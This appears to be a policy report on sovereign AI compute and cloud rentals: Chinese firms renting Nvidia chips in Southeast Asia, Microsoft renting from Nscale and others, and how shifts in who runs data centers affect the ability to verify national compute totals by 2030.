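Purchases of cloud infrastructure are more relevant. The Netherlands signed a framework agreement with STACKIT in April 2026, the same month the European Commission awarded its €180 million of sovereign cloud contracts. IT之家 also mentions tenders from the Danish state railway DSB, Swiss federal bodies and German public broadcasters that include sovereignty requirements.

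It is unclear how many of these customers are leaving an American company. A contract with STACKIT might replace one with Amazon or a government's own servers, or it might pay for something new. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders but doesn't guarantee how much customers will buy. The new supplier may also use American technology, as S3NS does.

The known contracts are also small compared with the market. Synergy expected European cloud spending to grow by about 24% in 2025, which would have brought it to around €76 billion. One percent of that is €760 million, or about 25 times the €30 million a year that the Commission's contracts could bring in. The growth in 2025 alone would have been nearly 500 times that €30 million.

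European suppliers describe a much larger change. Nextcloud, a German company that makes file-sharing and office software, says demand is five times what it was at the start of Trump's second term, and T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique. Neither figure comes with a starting amount. A company whose orders rose from €10 million to €40 million a year would have quadrupled its business but would have only about 0.04% of the European market. "Demand" may also include inquiries that never become contracts, and customers can run Nextcloud's software on an American company's machines.

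Fröhlich (2026) argues in *US-Infrastruktur boomt* that the global results of American storage and server companies could still conceal a loss of European business. Dell's revenue from AI servers was more than three times its storage revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and most of the AI investment was in the United States, so a decline in storage sales to Europe might not be visible in the total. Few of these companies publish detailed European figures. IBM publishes some, and its revenue in Germany fell by 5.5% that quarter, while its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa as a whole rose by 4.1%.

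IBM's German result fits Fröhlich's argument, but it covers all of the company's business for one quarter, and a weak economy or a few delayed contracts could also explain it. The larger cloud companies' regional figures are evidence against the argument. Alphabet's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by 15% in 2025, and Microsoft's revenue outside the United States grew by 17% in the year to June 2026, only slightly more slowly than its American revenue. These totals include advertising and office software, which could be hiding weaker cloud sales, but those older businesses would have had to grow unusually fast abroad to hide a large loss of cloud customers.

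Sovereignty policy is more likely to slow the growth of American cloud companies than to make their customers leave. A bank with hundreds of applications on Amazon's cloud would find it expensive to rewrite them, but it can easily put its next AI project on a local company's machines. Amazon would lose no existing revenue, and the bank's spending with it could still rise, but the foreign-run share of the bank's computing would shrink. Company accounts don't show this shift because they include only the work the company won. Market-share data would show it only after such decisions had added up to several hundred million euros a year.

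## Rentals by Chinese firms abroad and by American firms from foreign providers

American cloud companies can lose share of the world's rented compute even if no foreign customer moves to a national data center. Chinese companies rent large numbers of accelerators in Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia, often from local operators, and American companies rent from European, Australian and Gulf operators. Both kinds of rental increase non-American operators' sales, and neither has much to do with sovereign-compute policy.

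### The best-documented Chinese rentals

American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 those companies could legally rent the same chips abroad. The table lists the rentals with the most published detail.

| Customer | Operator | Host state | Accelerators | Published value | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion of hardware | Planned (March 2026) |
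| Tencent, according to press reports | Datasection | Japan | 5,000 B200s | $406 million over three years | Running |
| Tencent, according to press reports | Datasection | Australia | 10,000 B300s at first | $800 million over three years | Due to open from July 2026 |
| INF Tech | Not named | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | None | In use (November 2025) |
| ByteDance | Oracle | Malaysia | None published | None | Unclear |

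ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned to use 500 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The $2.5 billion is the price of the machines, not the rent ByteDance would pay. Aolani had leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, but its existing hardware was worth only about $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. It was unclear who was paying for an expansion 25 times that size.

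Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell marketing services, has published more about its prices. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a reposted news article, gives the values of the two contracts in the table. If every chip is available around the clock for three years, the price works out to $3.09 per accelerator-hour in Osaka and $3.04 in Sydney. The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent, as Wccftech also reports, but Datasection has not confirmed this.

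Datasection's revenue and chip counts are hard to reconcile. By October 2025 its AI business was earning about ¥4.5 billion a month, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). That is about $29 million, more than two and a half times what the Osaka contract would bring in. Datasection said it was operating 20,180 GPUs in May 2026, although its Sydney site was not due to open until July. The total may include chips on order, and the revenue may include more than rent.

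INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used its chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, 2026). Alibaba has also rented computing power in Malaysia. A company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for it in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

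On November 24 the US government blacklisted Speedmatrix, Megaspeed (a Singapore cloud company) and five related entities over suspected chip diversion, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Megaspeed had earlier denied evading export controls. Malaysia then told data center operators not to host or serve the seven, so Alibaba would need another operator for anything it still rents from Speedmatrix.

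### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made the most detailed estimate of the compute that Chinese companies access remotely. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

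By the same estimate, Chinese companies also have about 1.82 million H100-equivalents at home, so rentals would make up about 36% of China's compute. If the domestic figure is right, the share could be between 25% and 50%.

Most of the remote total rests on assumptions. The four rentals in the table with published chip counts add up to 53,300 accelerators, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. That is 13% of the central estimate. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty.

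A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backward from the compute that China's AI models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That agreement supports the national total more than it supports the split between rented and domestic chips.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents if press reports are accurate. King's upper bound of nine million is the total on the world rental market, so it is not a plausible estimate of what Chinese companies rent. The 670,000 figure falls within ChinaTalk's range, but both analyses draw on press reports and could contain the same errors.

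The domestic figure is uncertain too. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be about one million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, so rentals would account for about half of China's compute.

Training needs very fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the customer can be thousands of kilometers away. The delay in sending data over long distances is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training. According to Noah Tan, ByteDance and Alibaba have already trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia. China's own limits on sending personal data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

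### Who has the usage records

Aolani, Datasection and Oracle are all non-Chinese operators with chips outside China, so all three belong in China's cell A (foreign operator, foreign soil). The operator always has the billing records, so an American company has them only when it is the operator, as Oracle is in Johor. If ByteDance moved its work from Oracle to Aolani, China's foreign-operator share would stay the same, but an authority that collected reports only from American companies would no longer receive reports on that compute.

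Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). When a Chinese developer rents from one of them, the compute belongs in cell E (home operator, foreign soil). ChinaTalk's remote total includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, so part of the 1.03 million probably belongs in cell E too. No foreign operator bills for the accelerator-hours in either case.

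Even when the operator is foreign, its records may list an intermediary instead of the final user. Almost all of Datasection's AI revenue for the year to March 2026, ¥30.5 billion, came through an intermediary in Tokyo called NauNau Japan. A count based on the direct customer would put the Osaka chips in Japan's cell D (home operator, home soil) and make China's total too low. Datasection would have to report the final user to correct both countries' figures.

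ByteDance could cause a similar error without an intermediary. It has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and wanted the Malaysian cluster for research outside China and for customers worldwide. If its Singapore subsidiary signed the contract, an operator that didn't check the ultimate parent company would add about 90,000 H100-equivalents to Singapore's total.

American companies have the same information about their own Chinese customers, but they don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

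### What the November 2026 rule may do to demand

All four rentals with published chip counts far exceed the size at which the rule requires a license. Even INF Tech's cluster, the smallest, is nearly seven times that size if its chips are B200s.

The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Supporters of such controls consider it inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Six months before the rule, Noah Tan reported that supporters also expected controls to slow China's AI development, protect American developers' investments and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations.

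Nvidia took the opposite view, telling Tom's Hardware in a statement about the ByteDance deal that supplying clouds outside China would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States, and that export controls had already given the Chinese market to foreign competitors. Other objections in Noah Tan's article are that controls could provoke retaliation, as when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and could speed up China's development of its own chips. Southeast Asian data centers might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, though Chinese suppliers had very few to export.

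Forecasts of the lost business are rough. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager also said that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway, so half is probably too high an estimate of lost rentals.

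Investors also expect some damage. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center industry, fell by as much as 19% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. Malaysia's trade minister has told operators to comply with the US chip rules and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

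Some Chinese demand could survive the rule. Its exemption for recommender systems would help ByteDance with part of its business, but not with the model development it planned in Malaysia. Chinese companies could also rent from data centers in the United States, which the new license requirement doesn't seem to cover. According to Noah Tan, they have probably avoided this because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there. If they did rent there, American companies would have records of a larger share of China's compute.

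If Chinese firms rent less, the operators may find other customers. Datasection can cancel its contracts if American rules tighten, and its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said that replacing a customer might stop operations for about a week. That estimate may be optimistic, because he has an interest in reassuring investors and 10,000 chips are harder to rent out than a few hundred. But demand for accelerators is high, and a Korean or American customer might take the same machines, so a fall in Chinese rentals would not necessarily reduce cross-border rentals overall.

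Export controls could reduce the rented share of China's compute without China adding any chips at home. If half of the rentals ended and nothing replaced them, China would have less compute in total, and the rented share would fall from 36% to 22% by ChinaTalk's central estimates. A fall in rentals caused by export controls would therefore not be evidence that national programs are replacing foreign clouds.

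Evidence of replacement would have to include growth in domestic compute, which could also have other causes. In January 2026 China approved the import of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. ChinaTalk left these chips out of its total because the orders were unconfirmed. If the chips arrive and the companies rent less abroad, compute will have moved from cell A to cell D because the American and Chinese governments allowed a sale.

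The growth in rentals also depended on American rules. Datasection completed its plans for Osaka soon after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, according to MEXC. Chinese demand for foreign compute is therefore a poor guide to what French or Indian customers will do, because those customers can buy the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### American companies as customers

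American cloud companies have been short of data centers, so they have rented accelerators from foreign operators. The operators hold the usage records for these deals. The table gives the terms and dates the companies announced.

| Customer | Operator and headquarters | Location of the chips | Announced size | Announced start | Cell for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nebius, Netherlands | New Jersey | $17.4 billion through 2031 | In stages from 2025 | B |
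| Microsoft | Nscale, Britain | Texas | About 104,000 accelerators | Late 2026 | B |
| Microsoft | Nscale, Britain | Norway, Britain and Portugal | About 88,000 accelerators | In stages from 2026 | A |
| Microsoft | IREN, Australia | Texas | $9.7 billion over five years | In stages through 2026 | B |
| Meta | Nebius, Netherlands | Not announced | About $3 billion over five years | Late 2025 or early 2026 | A or B |
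| Unnamed American company | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | 50 megawatts | Not announced | A |

In October 2025, Nscale and Microsoft announced agreements covering nearly 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they would provide nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies access remotely.

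Much of this compute will be in the United States. More than half of Nscale's chips for Microsoft are to be in Texas, and Nebius and IREN are also using American sites. These rentals raise the American foreign-operator share without affecting the foreign-soil share. A count of cross-border rentals based only on chip location would miss them.

The largest American AI developers still rent mostly from American operators. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI names Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers. But Microsoft can pass on capacity it rents from Nscale, so an AI developer may use a foreign operator's chips while paying an American company.

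Renting out rented capacity can also lead to double counting. If Microsoft rents 1,000 accelerators from Nscale in Portugal and rents them out again to a French company, Nscale would report an American customer and Microsoft would report a French one. An authority that added the two reports would count 2,000 accelerators. It should assign the 1,000 to France and treat Microsoft as an intermediary.

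These deals have had little effect on market shares so far. The three contracts in the table with published prices are together worth about $30 billion, or roughly $6 billion a year. The world cloud market had an annual rate of about $670 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the foreign operators would have less than 1% of it even if they delivered everything in the contracts. Their share could grow quickly if American companies continue to run short of space and power.

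For some large deals, the customer's nationality is unknown. The Australian company Firmus agreed to supply about 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne to a "global technology firm", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). The compute belongs in the United States' cell A if the customer is American, or in Australia's cell D if it is Australian.

President Trump's threatened tax on American companies that build data centers abroad could lead them to rent more computing power from foreign providers. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) quotes Kenanga, a Malaysian research firm, as saying that only about 36% of American hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move to the United States. The rest needs to be close to its users, must stay abroad for legal reasons or would not have enough electricity at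 home. If the tax applied only to building, an American company could rent that capacity from a Malaysian operator, which would have the usage records. The details of the tax are unsettled, so it might cover rentals too.

### National data centers that sell abroad

The operator of a national data center can rent capacity to foreign companies if its own country doesn't use all of it. About 60% of Humain's new Nvidia capacity in Saudi Arabia (50 of 84 megawatts) will serve an American company, although the Saudi state is building up Humain to give the country its own AI industry.

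Counting the whole expansion as Saudi use would greatly understate the share of the country's AI compute that foreign companies run. For example, if Saudi organizations now used 60 megawatts and foreign companies ran 50 of them, the foreign-operator share would be 83%. If Saudi organizations then used the remaining 34 megawatts of Humain's expansion, their total would rise to 94 megawatts and the share would fall to 53%, with foreign companies still running 50 megawatts for Saudi customers. Counting all 84 megawatts as Saudi use would raise the total to 144 and make the share appear to fall to 35%, based on the same 50 megawatts.

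Once the expansion opens, Humain could also report on an American company's use of AI chips. American providers' reports on their foreign customers would not cover that use. A national program can therefore give outsiders a record of one country's computing even if it makes another country's computing harder to check.

The EU's gigafactories may do the same, because their operators can sell customers in any country the computing time that governments don't buy. China may already be doing so. kdwalmsley argues in *"Experts" wrong again* that foreign technology companies are renting spare Chinese data centers, partly because a data round trip between Guangdong and Singapore takes only 32.7 milliseconds. The argument shows that such a service is practical, but telling whether many customers have bought it would require sales figures. If a Singapore company rented this way, a Chinese operator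 would hold the usage records, and checking Singapore's declaration would require China's cooperation.

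## How far the visible share could fall by 2030

A country can double its domestic compute every year and still depend more on foreign operators, because the outcome depends on which of the two grows faster. Let R be the compute that a state's organizations rent from foreign operators, wherever the chips are, and D the compute that domestic operators run. The foreign-operator share is

R / (R + D)

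and it falls only when D grows by a larger percentage than R. Suppose R starts at 80 units and grows by 50% a year, while D starts at 20 and doubles each year:

| Year | R | D | Foreign-operator share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 3 | 270 | 160 | 63% |

The rented amount more than triples, but the share falls by 17 percentage points because foreign operators supply only 58% of the new units, compared with 80% of the original ones. They still add more compute than domestic operators, 190 units against 140. At these percentage growth rates, domestic operators would overtake foreign ones in the fifth year.

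Doubling every year is slower than the world market. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If R grew at that pace and D still doubled every year, R would reach 1,250 units after three years and the foreign-operator share would rise to 89%. A middle-sized country's rentals may grow more slowly, since American AI developers account for much of the market's growth. Still, a government could complete an ambitious program on time and see the foreign share rise.

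Because current law requires almost no provider reports, any projection of the visible share has to assume an agreement that requires them.

### What the published forecasts imply

The best-known forecasts come from the consultancy Deloitte and the research firm Gartner (2026), which both sell advice on sovereign technology. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, appears to have no commercial purpose.

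| Forecast | Published method | Effect on the foreign-operator share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte: companies outside the United States and China double their share of world AI compute from 10% by 2030 | None for the doubling | Falls, unless the new capacity serves foreign customers |
| Gartner: sovereign cloud spending outside China and North America rises from $9.1 billion in 2025 to $30.9 billion in 2027 | Available to clients | Falls for cloud services in general, unclear for AI |
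| Gartner: 65% of governments have some sovereignty requirements by 2028 | None | None by itself |
| Europe 2031: Europe hosts slightly over 5% of world AI compute in 2031, about the same as now | Chip supply limits and a list of announced sites | None by itself |

Deloitte also has a direct interest in the subject, since CNAS lists it as a partner in building Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Deloitte's 10% starting point comes from the Oxford census of cloud regions, which did not count chips, so the figure is at best a rough guide to compute.

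This estimate assumes that organizations outside the United States and China keep using 30% of the world's AI compute, and it counts every company based outside those two countries as domestic. If these companies serve only local customers, doubling their share of the world's AI compute from 10% to 20% would cut the foreign-operator share from 67% to 33%. But Nscale and Humain have begun renting capacity to American firms. If half of the added capacity were rented this way, the foreign-operator share would fall only to 50%.

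Deloitte's Malta firm words the forecast differently in a summary, writing that companies outside the two countries will double their domestic AI capacity. The two wordings imply very different amounts of capacity. *Data center demands*, from McKinsey, another consultancy with clients in this market, projects that AI data centers will need 156 gigawatts in 2030, up from 44 in 2025. A 10% share of the 2025 figure is 4.4 gigawatts. Doubling that share by 2030 would take 31 gigawatts, about seven times as much, while doubling the amount would take only 8.8 gigawatts and the share would fall to less than 6%.

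Gartner forecasts $80 billion of sovereign cloud spending in 2026, but China and North America account for 79% of it, and domestic companies already dominate both markets. Elsewhere, spending would grow by about 85% a year. (Gartner's regional figures for 2027 add up to $3.7 billion less than its stated total, so at least one figure is wrong.) Gartner analyst Rene Buest said American hyperscalers are not sovereign cloud providers outside the United States, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereign cloud surges as global tensions heat up*. The forecast therefore probably leaves out services such as the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and most of the growth it describes would not appear in American companies' billing records.

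That growth is about twice as fast as recent growth in all cloud spending outside the United States, so the condition for a falling share seems to hold for cloud services in general. It may not hold for AI, because Gartner (2026) expects in a separate forecast that worldwide spending on rented AI infrastructure will grow by 96% in 2026, to $42.3 billion, compared with 83% for sovereign cloud in Europe. The two forecasts overlap, because some sovereign spending is on AI, but they give no reason to think that local providers' share of accelerators is rising.

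Gartner also predicts that sovereign spending will shift 20% of current workloads from global to local providers. Fierce Network dates the shift to 2026, and ITPro's *How geopatriation is reshaping global cloud strategies* dates it to 2027. If the 20% applies to all current workloads, 16 of a country's 80 foreign-run units would move to domestic operators. But Gartner adds that 80% of sovereign spending will come from new systems or older ones not yet in the cloud. The 20% may therefore refer to the rest of that spending, which is about $3.3 billion in 2026 outside China and North America. That is about 1% of what customers outside the United States spend on cloud services in a year. The smaller figure fits better with market shares, which have barely moved.

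Predictions about policy are even harder to convert into estimates of compute. A government can introduce a sovereignty requirement that a hyperscaler's local region satisfies, which would leave the foreign-operator share unchanged. Gartner (2025) expects more than 75% of enterprises outside the United States to have a digital sovereignty strategy by 2030, but those strategies could also leave the share unchanged.

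Gartner (2026) also predicts that countries building a sovereign AI stack will need to spend at least 1% of GDP on AI infrastructure by 2029. For an economy of $500 billion, that is $5 billion, enough for about 100,000 accelerators at gigafactory prices. Few countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars, so a typical program would have to grow at least tenfold.

Europe 2031 explains its method most fully. It estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 by 2031, with growth slowing as chipmakers run short of lithography machines. Its estimate for Europe is the sum of existing and announced AI sites of at least 10 megawatts, which comes to about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back. The United States would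 have a little under 70%, China 15% and the rest of the world 11%.

These are shares by location, so they don't show who would run the compute. Europe 2031 also warns that companies may never build some of the announced sites and that its list may miss others. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because they knew too little about its plans.

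Recent ownership figures give little support to Deloitte's forecast. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share could fall by 2030, but most of the drop would have to come from data centers that don't exist yet.

### Three scenarios for a middle-sized state

The effect of new data centers on the visible share depends mainly on who runs them. Take a state that uses 100 units of compute at the end of 2026: 50 from foreign operators abroad, 30 from foreign operators at home and 20 from domestic operators. The scenarios share these invented assumptions:

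- The state's use grows by about 50% a year, to 500 units at the end of 2030.
- New national sites supply 200 of those units. The other 300 have the same mix of operators and locations as the original 100.
- The new sites are full and serve only customers from the state.
- Every foreign operator reports all of its customers' use, and no domestic operator or local partner reports anything.

| Scenario | Visible units | Visible share | Units outside the reports | Foreign-soil share |
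|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (end of 2026) | 80 | 80% | 20 | 50% |
| Hyperscalers run the new sites | 440 | 88% | 60 | 30% |
| Local partners run them without reporting | 240 | 48% | 260 | 30% |
| Domestic operators run them | 240 | 48% | 260 | 30% |

The amount of compute in the reports at least triples in every scenario. The foreign-soil share falls to 30% whoever runs the new sites.

The visible share is the same with local partners as with domestic operators, but the gap is easier to close with partners. Their contracts with American suppliers could require them to pass on usage totals by customer state. If the suppliers then reported those totals, the visible share would return to 88%, though the evidence would be weaker than a hyperscaler's own invoices. With a fully domestic operator, only the state could require a report.

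The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the scenario where domestic operators run the new sites and the visible share is 48%.

| Changed assumption | Visible share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers run the new sites | 88% |
| Only half of the new capacity opens, and customers get the missing 100 units from the existing mix of operators | 64% |
| Use outside the new sites reaches 600 units instead of 300 | 60% |
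| The new sites sell a third of their capacity abroad | 55% |
| Foreign operators with a quarter of the rentals do not report | 36% |
| Foreign operators start with 60 units instead of 80 | 36% |

Changing the operator moves the result by 40 percentage points, while no other change moves it by more than 16. Knowing who will run a government's accelerators, and whether that company must report, is therefore much more useful than forecasting how many the government will install.

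Most states will probably end up with a mixture. Of the AI data centers that Richardson and colleagues recorded, measured by investment, 56% had American operators and 25% had unidentified ones. If the 200 new units had the same mix, the visible share would fall modestly or not at all, to between 70% and 80% in 2030, depending on who operates the unidentified part.

This range may be too high for states with active programs. The data end in 2024, and newer projects are less likely to name a foreign partner. American companies also had some role, as owners, funders, suppliers or operators, in 93% of the AI investment in Richardson and colleagues' data. That includes 37% of all the investment for which no American company was the identified operator. If domestic companies run most of those sites, the visible share will be closer to 48% than the 2024 data suggest.

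### Which declarations would lose a check

Foreign operators' reports cannot cover much of the compute in the United States or China, because domestic companies run most of it. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*.

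The exceptions are Chinese companies' rentals abroad and Microsoft's rentals from companies such as Nscale, but other countries' sovereignty programs have little effect on either. Foreign cloud companies would also have no usage records for chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

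States that have rented heavily from foreign companies and are now building compute under domestic operators would lose the check that foreign operators' records provide. In the scenarios, the compute such a state could hide rises from 20 units to 260, more than the 240 that foreign operators would have on record. India and South Korea fit this description best, because their programs pay domestic companies to run the chips. In France and Germany, the result depends partly on how many customers choose partner-run clouds. A country would keep this check if it continued renting from hyperscalers and built little, or if it paid for compute run by a foreign operator, as Canada did with its award to Cohere.

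### Whether small programs matter

Most of these programs are tiny by the standards of the largest AI companies. A $300 million program buys about 6,000 accelerators at $50,000 each, including the building. If a government hid all of them, the error would be far smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Even Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site that serves Anthropic in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Missing reports from middle-sized states should therefore matter little to an agreement meant to compare American and Chinese totals.

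A cluster with a trivial share of world compute can still be large enough to break an agreement that limits what a single developer may train. If those 6,000 accelerators were H100s, they could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilization, more than seven times the notification threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Smaller states can also host other countries' work, as Malaysia has done for Chinese developers. If the operators there didn't report, the United States or China could use compute in a third country that appeared in nobody's records. This would weaken the check on the largest states, a check that is assumed to be safe in the argument from size.

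The programs are small now but may grow. Europe 2031 lists announced gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totaling almost 24 gigawatts, about 80% of the world's AI data center capacity at the start of 2026. Some of these projects will fail, and American companies will operate or use much of the Emirati capacity. But an agreement negotiated now would have to work when at least some of the projects are running, and it is easier to add a reporting duty to an operator's contract before the site opens.

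Other records could fill part of the gap, including chip-license files, energy reports, public computing centers' allocation lists and customs data. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz used customs data to show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
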